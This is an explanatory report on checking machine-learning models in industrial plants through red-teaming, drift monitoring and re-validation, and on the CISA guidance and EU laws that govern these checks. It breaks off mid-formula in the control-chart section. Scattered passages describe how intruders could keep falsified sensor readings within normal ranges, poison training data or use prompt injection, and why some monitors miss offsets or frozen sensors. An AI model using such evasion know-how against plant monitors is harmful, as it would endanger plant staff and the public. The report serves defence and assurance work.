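# Red-teaming, anomaly detection and re-validation of AI models in industrial operation

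## Industrial models, how they go wrong, and three ways to check them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and valves. Power plants, waterworks and factories depend on it. Many of them now also use machine-learning models, which are programs that engineers fit to past data instead of writing every rule by hand. These industrial models predict breakdowns, estimate quantities that no instrument measures, suggest settings to operators and, in some cases, control valves directly.

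A model that passed its tests at installation can go wrong later because plants age and change and because people can tamper with data. Operators have three main ways to check for this. They can attack the model (red-teaming), watch and log its behaviour while it runs (monitoring, which relies on anomaly detection), and test it again in simulation before an updated version goes live (re-validation). All three supply assurance, which means evidence, and an argument from that evidence, that a system will do what it should and avoid specified harms.

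### The layers of a plant

The basic unit of operational technology (OT) is the control loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level of liquid in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, then makes the correction. In a closed loop, the result feeds back into the next correction. In an open loop, the output follows fixed settings, and in manual mode people do all the controlling. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

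The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. A refinery or power station connects its controllers with a distributed control system (DCS), which sends them setpoints. A company with pipelines or power lines over long distances uses a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system for much the same purpose. Operators follow the process on control-room screens, and a database called a historian stores the readings.

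Engineers commonly sort all this equipment into levels with the Purdue model, a reference scheme from the 1990s. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with eight partner agencies, assigns typical uses of AI to each level:

| Level | What sits there | Typical uses of AI |
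|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that models learn from |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including the historian | Failure prediction; recommendations to operators |
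| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of exported plant data |

A reading passes through several stages before it reaches a model at level 3, and a fault, a wrong configuration or an intruder can alter it at any of them. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes how a transmitter filters out noise, amplifies the raw signal and converts it to a standard form before a controller receives it. The value then crosses a network and enters the historian.

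### What the models do

Failure-prediction models use a machine's history, such as vibration, temperature and repair records, to estimate whether it will break down within a given period. They can run on stored data, and a delay of a few minutes hardly matters.

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure from others that are easy to measure. *A Text-Based Knowledge-Embedded Soft Sensing Modeling Approach for General Industrial Process Tasks* (2025) lists reasons a physical instrument may be unsuitable: uncertain measuring conditions, expensive upkeep, and slow offline analysis. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of mineral thickening, where solids settle out of a slurry. A soft sensor continuously estimates the concentration of the material drawn off at the bottom, because that concentration governs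 how efficiently the plant removes water and how safely it can store the waste.

Plant detectors monitor a physical process for faults or attacks. They use anomaly detection, which flags data that departs from a learned or specified model of normal behaviour.

Closed-loop controllers, which are rarer, choose settings and apply them. The next example, a distillation column in Japan, uses one.

Language models are the newest type of model in industrial operations. CISA places them mostly on business networks, but products from 2026 are closer to the process controls. Honeywell, which makes control systems, released an assistant for its DCS in March after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies. *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) reports the company's claim that the system predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average. *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations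 at TotalEnergies refinery* (Control Global, 2026) lists the uses that TotalEnergies tried at Port Arthur, including predicting steam disturbances and, from January 2026, guidance on alarms. Honeywell has since promoted AI agents, which are software that takes actions by itself. SME Channels describes them as acting on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies. Indian Chemical News reports a pilot with the petrochemicals company Borouge and a plan to start sales in the third quarter of 2026. These are a vendor's claims in the trade press, so they are better evidence of where the products are heading than of how well they work.

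### Advice and commands

Safety depends greatly on whether a model's output goes to a person or to an actuator. CISA calls these passive and active systems, and warns that a problem in an active system can escalate before operators notice it.

The model for the Japanese column first advised operators and later controlled the column directly. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, operators were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and the control-system maker Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and used it to train a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward). *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes the rollout. For six months, operators reviewed the model's settings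 and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the engineers let the model control the column itself, within rule-based limits. They kept the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block a dangerous action), and operators could switch the model off.

During those six months, a bad setting could take effect only if an operator accepted it. Afterwards, it would reach the valves unless a limit, an interlock or a watchful operator stopped it. An error could therefore have worse consequences even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

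Some arrangements fall between advice and direct control. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language model that plans how to recover from a fault. A separate symbolic or simulation-based validator checks every proposal before any equipment moves. Soft sensors are a less obvious case. Their estimates are advice when a person reads them, but when a controller uses an estimate as a measurement, an error in it moves a valve without anyone's approval. Zong and colleagues note that biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

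AI advice can also cause harm if people stop checking it. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety-related information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

### A generator model

CISA describes a simple fictional case of an industrial model. A plant has costly generator failures and wants a model that detects potential failures 30 days in advance. The model learns from sensor readings and maintenance records. The plant hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires false alarms to be rare so that operators don't tire of them. The risk CISA identifies is that the plant replaces equipment too early.

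A second example in the same guidance describes a predictive-maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. Combined, the two examples describe a model that forecasts generator failures a month ahead but cannot control the generator. The worst it can do directly is give bad advice, either by recommending the replacement of a good part or by failing to flag a bad one.

However, the model is hard to check. Engineers score its predictions against the ground truth, the correct answer confirmed later, which can take 30 days to arrive and sometimes never does. If the maintenance crew replaces a bearing after a warning, the generator keeps running, and unless the old bearing shows clear damage, nobody can tell whether it would have failed.

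### Four ways a sound model goes bad

Suppose that the generator model worked well when the plant installed it.

**A sensor fails.** If the zero point of a vibration sensor drifts upwards, the readings from a healthy generator bearing begin to look like those from a worn one. A slightly wrong sensor is harder to notice than one that stops altogether. Zong and colleagues distinguish a fixed offset, which shifts every reading by the same amount, from a proportional distortion, which shifts large readings more than small ones.

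**The process changes.** The crew fits a bearing from a different manufacturer, or the plant goes from steady running to daily starts and stops. The sensor readings are still correct, but the model is out of date. According to Zong and colleagues, the usual causes in process plants include new feedstock, maintenance and a change in control policy, and in mineral thickening several of these affect one model at once. Field engineers often know what has changed and have recorded it in a shift report, but the model has no way to use that report.

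**Somebody manipulates the data.** Stouffer and colleagues list inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents an OT system may face, whether to disguise unauthorised changes or to provoke a harmful response. An intruder could keep the vibration readings sent to the generator model at a healthy value while the bearing wears out, or fake symptoms so that the plant takes a working generator offline. Corrupted training data would harm the next version of the model. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction.

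**An update breaks something.** Engineers retrain the model to fix one of these problems, and the new version does better on recent data but worse on some condition that the old one handled. Zong and colleagues warn of this regression and add that changing a validated model's parameters invalidates its certification. They instead leave the model frozen and correct its output. A language model processes shift logs and maintenance records to estimate which kind of mismatch is likely. A statistical procedure then combines this estimate with plant data and applies a bounded correction, or none when the evidence is weak. On a thickening process and a public penicillin-fermentation dataset, the method cut the average error by more than 20% in major shift settings. The correction still changes the number that operators receive, so the need for validation seems to move to the new component.

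The causes can be hard to tell apart from the data alone. A slowly drifting sensor and an intruder who alters its readings gradually may leave the same values in the historian, but the first calls for a technician and the second for a security team.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation it learned, that can make it less accurate. A little notation makes the two parts clear. Write X for the inputs and y for the right answer. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

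P(X, y) = P(y | X) × P(X)

P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(y | X) is how likely each answer is given those inputs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(y | X) real drift.

An unusually hot summer changes the inputs. The generator runs warmer, but any given combination of temperature and vibration carries the same risk of failure as before. The relation between readings and risk changes if the crew fits a bearing that can withstand vibration that would have wrecked the old one. The readings may look just like last year's, but they now indicate less danger, so the model raises false warnings.

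Cerqueira and colleagues explain that software can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone, but detecting real drift typically requires labels, meaning confirmed right answers. For the generator model, these labels arrive late or not at all.

The word "virtual" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the change is harmless. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes how inputs can move into a region that was sparse in the earlier data, where the model was never accurate. The hot summer might do this, but it might not. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller at ENEOS held the column stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant. This is a single success reported by the seller, but it does show that a change in conditions need not ruin a model.

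Both kinds of drift can occur together, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls mixed drift. The creeping vibration sensor is an example because its readings rise, which changes the inputs, and a given reading now indicates a healthier bearing than before, which changes the relation between readings and bearing condition.

Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. A new bearing causes an abrupt change. Drift is called gradual when old and new conditions coexist for a time, as when the plant alternates between an old and a new fuel, using the new one on more and more days until it takes over. The creeping sensor is an example of incremental drift, in which a single condition changes continuously.

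### The three checks

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, so that its owners find the weaknesses before others do. It mainly tests for weaknesses to manipulated data. For example, a team might alter the generator's recorded vibration in small steps to learn how much bearing wear it can hide before somebody notices. The team can also imitate an awkward sensor fault and observe how the model responds. But an exercise tests the model and the plant only as they are that week, so it doesn't cover later changes, such as a bearing replaced the following month.

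A model monitor continuously checks a model's inputs, outputs or errors. In CISA's maintenance example, statistical process control flags unusual values in the predicted downtime, and a log records the timestamp, inputs and outputs so that engineers can later reconstruct what happened. Monitoring is mainly for detecting failing sensors and changed processes, which tend to occur without warning. It may also catch clumsy manipulation, but an attacker who keeps every value within its usual range has a fair chance of avoiding detection. A more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms, each of which takes up some of the operators' attention.

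Re-validation means testing again whether a model is fit for use after the model, its data or its plant has changed. Engineers run the candidate model (the updated version awaiting approval) in a simulated plant and compare it with the incumbent model (the version now in service). They may then run a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real controllers or devices to the simulated process, and use shadow mode, in which the candidate runs on live data without affecting the plant. Re-validation is mainly meant to catch updates that break something. It also helps when the process has changed, but only if someone knows about the change and adds it to the simulator. If neither version is fit for use, the remaining option is fallback, a return to conventional automation or manual control.

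### Watching the plant and watching the model

A plant detector and a model monitor can use the same statistics, so they are easy to confuse. The plant detector checks the generator itself and should raise an alarm when, for example, a bearing overheats. The model monitor checks the model that forecasts the generator's failures. If a temperature sensor drifts and the forecasts become worthless, the monitor should raise an alarm even though the generator is in perfect order.

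A real fault in the generator also produces strange inputs and forecasts, so the monitor may well go off when the model is working correctly. Staff then need a source of information other than the model to find out whether the generator or the model is at fault. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including the human senses.

The distinction also affects how far the research applies, because much of the literature on industrial anomaly detection is about plant detectors. A high detection rate in one of those studies means that the detector found faults or attacks in a physical process. It does not measure how soon an operator would learn that a model had gone stale. Plant detectors also go stale. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review, describes drift as very common in data streams.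 A detector that learned what was normal before the generator's overhaul may keep flagging a good new bearing until someone retrains the detector, and the retrained version is then a candidate model like any other.

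## What agencies, laws and standards ask of operators

Several governments and standards bodies have written down what they expect of operators who use AI models in industry. Their documents are good evidence of what an inspector, insurer or customer may ask for, but poor evidence that the checks work. Agencies can recommend red-teaming, for example, without anyone having measured how many weaknesses it finds in a power plant.

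The most specific advice for OT is CISA's guidance of 3 December 2025, which is voluntary. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation are binding, but their main duties for industrial models have not yet taken effect.

### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies behind the guidance come from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. BP and several technology companies contributed, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell monitoring products for industrial networks.

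CISA recommends that operators test an AI system in stages. They begin on equipment set aside for testing, where crude tests are acceptable because they allow quick changes. As the system matures, they move to more realistic equipment that is still separate from the running plant, including hardware-in-the-loop setups. The system goes into production only after these stages, and testing continues there. Virtualised controllers, software copies of the real ones, can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter. An operator without a test facility can instead ask the vendor what it tested and whether those tests depended on particular operating systems or protocols.

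The condition for moving into production is "sufficient testing", which CISA does not define. CISA sets no minimum duration or error limit and does not list the operating conditions to cover. A plant that tests a new generator model during a week of steady operation and one that tests it through a year of starts, stops and trips could both claim to have followed the advice.

The advice on monitoring is more detailed. Operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log the inputs and outputs, and keep a record of a known good state so that they can restore it from a backup. The log should record the AI system under its own identity, separate from people and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell whether a model or an operator changed a setpoint. CISA also wants operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and the ratio of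 false to true positives.

Suppose the generator is approaching a failure on one day in 200, and the model flags 90% of those days and 5% of the healthy ones. Over 1,000 days it gives four or five correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so roughly one warning in twelve is right. CISA gives no figure for how many false alarms are acceptable. In its example of a fictional generator plant, the only requirement is that they be "rare".

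CISA covers red-teaming in one line, in its example of a predictive-maintenance system: "Regularly evaluate AI system functions, identifying vulnerabilities and testing resilience." It does not specify who should attack the model, how much access they should have, whether they may touch the live plant, or how often to test. CISA also tells operators to add adversarial inputs and data poisoning to their threat models, and refers security teams to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A team could use these to choose its attacks, but it would still have to decide what counts as passing.

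CISA advises operators to continuously validate and refine models in simulated environments before deployment, but it does not specify how closely the simulator must match the plant. It also advises them to keep updating models with new plant data to make them more precise. Each update produces another candidate model, so an operator who follows both pieces of advice needs a rule for how much testing to do after a routine retraining, which the guidance does not provide.

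To prepare for model failures, CISA tells operators to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems and to add the new ways AI can fail to their safety and incident procedures. It also suggests contract terms that require the vendor to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice and let the operator control when AI features are switched on or off.

Some of the vagueness is reasonable, because the guidance covers dams, road traffic and wastewater, and no single error limit would suit all of them. But operators will need another source to judge whether a particular test is good enough.

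### What the agencies concede

The agencies consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions would be adequate for OT. They observe that current international AI standards mostly fit office IT, and warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of critical infrastructure. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

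The problem with safety certification is partly one of arithmetic. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with equipment whose job is to prevent accidents, such as an automatic shutdown system. Its general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. For a function in continuous use, the second of its four grades requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

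P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate λ is below one in a million per hour takes about three million failure-free hours, or some 340 years on one machine. At that rate, the probability of no failures over that time is 0.05. Engineers of conventional equipment have the same problem, but they can rely on known failure rates for components, an analysis of how each part can fail, and strict rules for writing software. A neural network is much harder to analyse part by part, so this usual substitute for centuries of testing is largely unavailable.

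### Which models European law covers

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An industrial model can fall into this class as a safety component of critical infrastructure or as part of a regulated product.

The infrastructure category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 of the Act describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property. Chemical plants are not on the list, so the model that works the valves of the distillation column at Yokkaichi would fall outside this category if the column were in Europe.

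The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, they add the condition that the operator must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive. The same model at a smaller utility without that status would therefore not be high-risk.

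The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI that serves as a pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predictive maintenance for pipelines |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
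| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to the control room; tools used only for cybersecurity |

Like the pressure sensor, a soft sensor that estimates water pressure for a monitoring system would seem to qualify. The generator model probably would not. The Commission excludes the pipeline tool because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it, and the same is true of a model that can only read data and recommend repairs. This is arguable, though, because McCann FitzGerald's summary lists, among the functions that do count, detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed.

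The Commission's examples for electricity are harder to reconcile. It counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, but excludes one that detects them for a human operator to check, reasoning that this merely enriches the operator's decision. The same anomaly detector in a plant could fit both descriptions, and its classification may depend on how the supplier words its intended purpose.

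In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, including its definition of a safety component. The definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks might be used only to save chemicals, yet a bad dose could harm people who drink the water. It would be difficult to exclude that model from the definition unless something else reliably prevented the bad dose.

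The draft guidelines predate this amendment and are not binding. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them anyway, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

The European Commission sets out two conditions for an AI system to be high-risk under the rules for regulated products. The system must be a safety component of a product that EU product law covers, or be such a product itself, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. The list of products includes pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres, so a model at a chemical plant could still be high-risk by this route.

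### When the duties begin

The July amendment also delayed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from **2 December 2027** to infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from **2 August 2028** to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The infrastructure rules were originally due in August 2026. The European Union said it delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

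If a supplier lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, that unit and later identical ones stay outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for municipal waterworks.

An operator may therefore prefer to leave an ageing model alone, because a redesign would bring the full set of duties, even though drift is a reason to change it. The amendment does not settle whether retraining the same model on newer data counts as a significant change in design, a question that will matter to many plants.

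### Logs, accuracy and monitoring

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the AI system or has it developed and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant operator is usually a deployer, but an operator that builds a model for its own use is both.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that it records events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires them to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Record keeping*, a compliance guide from aai-institute, explains that deployers have the same minimum. Six months of logs would cover several rounds of 30-day forecasts from a generator model, but an engineer who suspects seasonal drift could not use them to compare this summer's behaviour with last summer's. An operator who wants to catch slow changes will need to keep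 logs for longer.

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also cope with faults and errors as far as possible, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans, and resist attempts to manipulate it, including poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. A related article requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines beforehand. This is stricter than CISA's advice because the provider can't choose the thresholds after seeing the results, though the law doesn't specify their values.

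The Act does not explicitly require red-teaming of industrial models. It uses the term "adversarial testing" for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. A provider of a high-risk soft sensor might well need to attack its own product to show that it resists manipulation, but the provider can choose the method. Under the July amendment, systems that meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital products, can count as meeting those of Article 15.

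After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan. In July 2026 the European Union removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans and asked it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the infrastructure rules apply. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and suspend its use.

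Whether this amounts to effective monitoring depends on the plan. A provider could track how often its model crashes and still learn little about drift. Even a diligent provider may have to wait for the ground truth before it can check the model's predictions.

### When an updated model counts as a new one

Before selling or installing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

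Systems that keep learning in service are an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a water company uses a high-risk model to estimate pressure. The provider's documents state that the model will adjust itself every month to recent data, with fixed inputs and a fixed limit on its error. An adjustment within those bounds shouldn't need a new assessment. Replacing the model with a different kind of neural network probably would. Using the model's estimates to control a pump probably would too, even if its parameters stay the same, provided the original assessment covered only showing the estimates to operators.

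The law is therefore less strict than Zong and colleagues' view that any change to a validated model's parameters invalidates its certification. Providers benefit under the law from planning their updates, but they also have a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as they can, and a very broad description would weaken the check.

For infrastructure, the provider assesses the system itself. Article 43 prescribes "internal control", with no outside body, for every category in Annex III except biometrics. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other categories. Until it does, when a retrained pressure model needs a fresh assessment, the company responsible for the model examines its own work and keeps the documents in case an authority asks for them.

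An operator can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. A plant that retrains a vendor's model beyond what the vendor planned could become responsible for the whole assessment. The July amendment specifies that the original provider must supply the new one with technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

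### Machines that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation applies to industrial robots, presses and other machines from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", such as a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close and keeps learning from its footage. This is more than the AI Act requires for a pressure sensor in a city's water supply.

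The Regulation also requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and range of movement and to be correctable at any time. Their safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum. For safety software in general, a record of the versions installed after the sale must remain available for five years, which would help an investigator determine which version of a model was running on the day of an accident.

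The phrase "self-evolving" fits a model that keeps learning at the plant, but it is a weaker fit for one that engineers trained once and then froze. Manufacturers of frozen models could therefore argue that the special rules don't apply to them, even though a frozen model can be just as wrong about a person in the robot's path.

Machinery also used to come fully under the AI Act. To avoid the overlap, the European Union exempted it from most of the Act in July 2026 and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, logs and monitoring after sale, and must apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, machines that learn will be subject to the Machinery Regulation without these added requirements.

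### Technical standards

Laws leave standards to define terms such as "appropriate accuracy". CISA directs operators to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body. The main one is TS 104 223, a baseline of cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI based it on a British code of practice and organised it into 13 principles that cover the stages from design to disposal. ETSI has since adopted the baseline as a European Standard, EN 304 223.

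The ETSI baseline comes closer than the other documents to naming all three checks. Developers must test a system's security before releasing it, and operators must test it again before deploying it, preferably with independent testers. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and should analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by drift or data poisoning. A major update counts as a new version and needs new security tests. These requirements all concern security. None of them measures how well a model predicts failures, so a model could pass every test and still miss a worn bearing. The baseline is also one of the standards CISA was referring to when it warned of a poor fit with OT.

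ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, address AI in functional safety in their joint technical report TR 5469 (2024). The report sorts AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can verify it. Uses range from models that make automatic decisions within a safety function, such as a soft sensor that can trigger an emergency shutdown, to models kept separate enough that they cannot affect a safety function, such as a read-only generator model. The report also distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no known set of methods is enough.

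A technical report of this kind only gives guidance, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC began work on a specification, TS 22440, to set requirements. In the meantime, the practical choice is often to leave the safety function to conventional equipment and keep the model out of it. ENEOS did much the same when it kept its alarms and interlocks.

### Rules for particular sectors

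Some sector rules apply to industrial AI models even though they don't mention AI. In North America, the mandatory standards of NERC, the electric grid's reliability regulator, require operators of the most important control systems to test software changes before introducing them and to keep security logs for at least 90 days. These rules are meant to catch changes that weaken security, so following them would not show that a retrained load-forecasting model had become less accurate.

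American law also requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computers and automated systems, and to review the assessment every five years, though a model could drift considerably between reviews.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States advised in a joint 2024 paper that the scrutiny of an AI system should match its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The paper sets out considerations for developers and creates no new requirements, so a nuclear operator must still satisfy its regulator under the ordinary safety rules.

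The table compares the main documents on the three checks.

| Document | Binding? | Red-teaming | Monitoring and logging | Re-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance (2025) | No | "Regularly", with no method | Log inputs and outputs; set safe bounds; detect anomalies | Staged tests and simulation; no pass mark |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 (infrastructure) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Not by name; systems must resist manipulation | Automatic logs, kept at least six months; monitoring plan | New assessment after a substantial modification |
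| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027; AI additions by 2 August 2028 | Not by name; protection against corruption | Safety decisions kept one year; software versions five years | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety components; new assessment after a substantial modification |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | No, unless a contract or law adopts it | Security tests, preferably independent | Log actions; analyse for drift and attacks | New security tests after a major update |
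| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Discusses hostile inputs | Discusses supervision of the model | Discusses virtual and physical tests |

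## How monitoring and logging work, and what theory says they can catch

CISA advises operators to monitor their models, and the EU AI Act will require some of them to, but neither prescribes a method. An operator first has to choose what to measure. A model's inputs and outputs are available as soon as it runs. Its error is more informative, but the operator can't calculate it until the true values are known. Statisticians have worked out how often a monitor will raise false alarms and how quickly it will detect a given change, but their standard results assume data with simpler statistical properties than most plant data has.

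### What a monitor can measure

Suppose the generator model reads vibration, bearing temperature and electrical load, and outputs a risk score from 0 to 100 each day. All numbers for this generator are illustrative.

The simplest monitor checks that each input is within a fixed range. It would catch a temperature of −40°C from a broken sensor, or a value that arrives in Fahrenheit after someone replaces a transmitter. It would miss a vibration sensor that reads 3 mm/s too high if the reading is still within the range. Similarly, Blakely (2026) points out in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that an intruder who knows the usual range and stays inside it won't set off the plant's own limit alarms.

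A monitor can instead check how fast a value changes, but this has blind spots too. Adding a constant to every reading doesn't change the differences between consecutive readings. A frozen sensor's readings don't change at all, so they vary less than a healthy sensor's, which always contain some noise. Blakely tested both faults on a plant detector that uses rates of change. The detector did no better than chance on the constant offset, and it ranked sensors frozen at abnormal values as less suspicious than healthy ones. Detectors that compare levels caught these frozen sensors easily, but they could miss a sensor frozen at a normal value. A good monitor therefore combines several kinds of check, including one for readings that are too steady.

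The model's output, a risk score, is convenient to monitor because it is a single number. If an input drifts but barely affects the model, the score stays about the same and nobody needs to act. However, operators can't tell from the score alone whether a bearing is worn or a sensor is faulty.

An independent estimate helps to separate these cases. Engineers can use a heat balance to calculate the expected bearing temperature from the load and the cooling water, and track how far the measured value departs from it. They can also fit a second sensor, but if the two disagree, it isn't clear which is wrong, so plants often fit three where the reading matters and go with the majority. The estimates have to be independent, because one fault or intruder can alter both signals if they pass through the same transmitter or historian. An intruder who understands the process can also change several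 readings together so that the heat balance still holds, which is one of the disturbances Blakely simulated.

The most direct measure is the model's error, the difference between what it predicted and what happened. Measuring error can reveal drift even when the inputs haven't changed.

### Comparing recent data with old data

Inputs can drift without leaving their range, so a monitor often compares a recent window of data with a reference window from a time when the model worked well. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which estimates how often two samples would differ this much if they came from the same distribution. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value x, it takes the share of reference readings at or below x, F_ref(x), and the same share for recent readings, F_new(x). It then finds the largest gap between them:

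D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

If each window holds n independent readings and nothing has changed, the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. With 100 readings in each window, that threshold is 0.19. With 2,880 readings, or one day of readings taken every 30 seconds, it is 0.036. If vibration is normally distributed, a rise in its average of a tenth of a standard deviation produces a gap of about 0.04. The test would often flag this change even though it may make no difference to the forecasts. With this much data, it is better to choose the threshold by checking past records for the size of gap at which the model's accuracy starts to fall.

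A monitor that tests 50 plant inputs every day at the 5% level will flag two or three a day on average, even when nothing has changed. Testing each input separately can also miss a change in how they move together. For example, load and bearing temperature might each keep the same spread of values but stop rising and falling together, which could mean a cooling problem. One way to catch this is to train a classifier to distinguish old rows of data from new ones. If it does clearly better than guessing on rows held back from training, the joint distribution of the inputs has changed.

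### Control charts

Two-sample tests suit a weekly or monthly review. For values that arrive one at a time, engineers use control charts, which Walter Shewhart introduced to manufacturing in the 1920s. A Shewhart chart uses the average μ and standard deviation σ from a period when all was well. It raises an alarm when a new value x falls outside these limits:

μ − 3σ ≤ x ≤ μ + 3σ

If the values are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370 values. Statisticians call such a wait the average run length.

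Suppose the generator's risk score normally averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so the Shewhart chart's limits are 35 and 65. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* contains 15 simulated values that can stand in for daily scores. The first seven come from that normal distribution. From day 8 the true average is about 56.5, perhaps because the vibration sensor has drifted. None of the eight later scores exceeds 65, so the chart raises no alarm.

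A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead. It converts each score into standard deviations from the average, y = (x − μ)/σ, and updates a running total:

C⁺(today) = max(0, C⁺(yesterday) + y − k)

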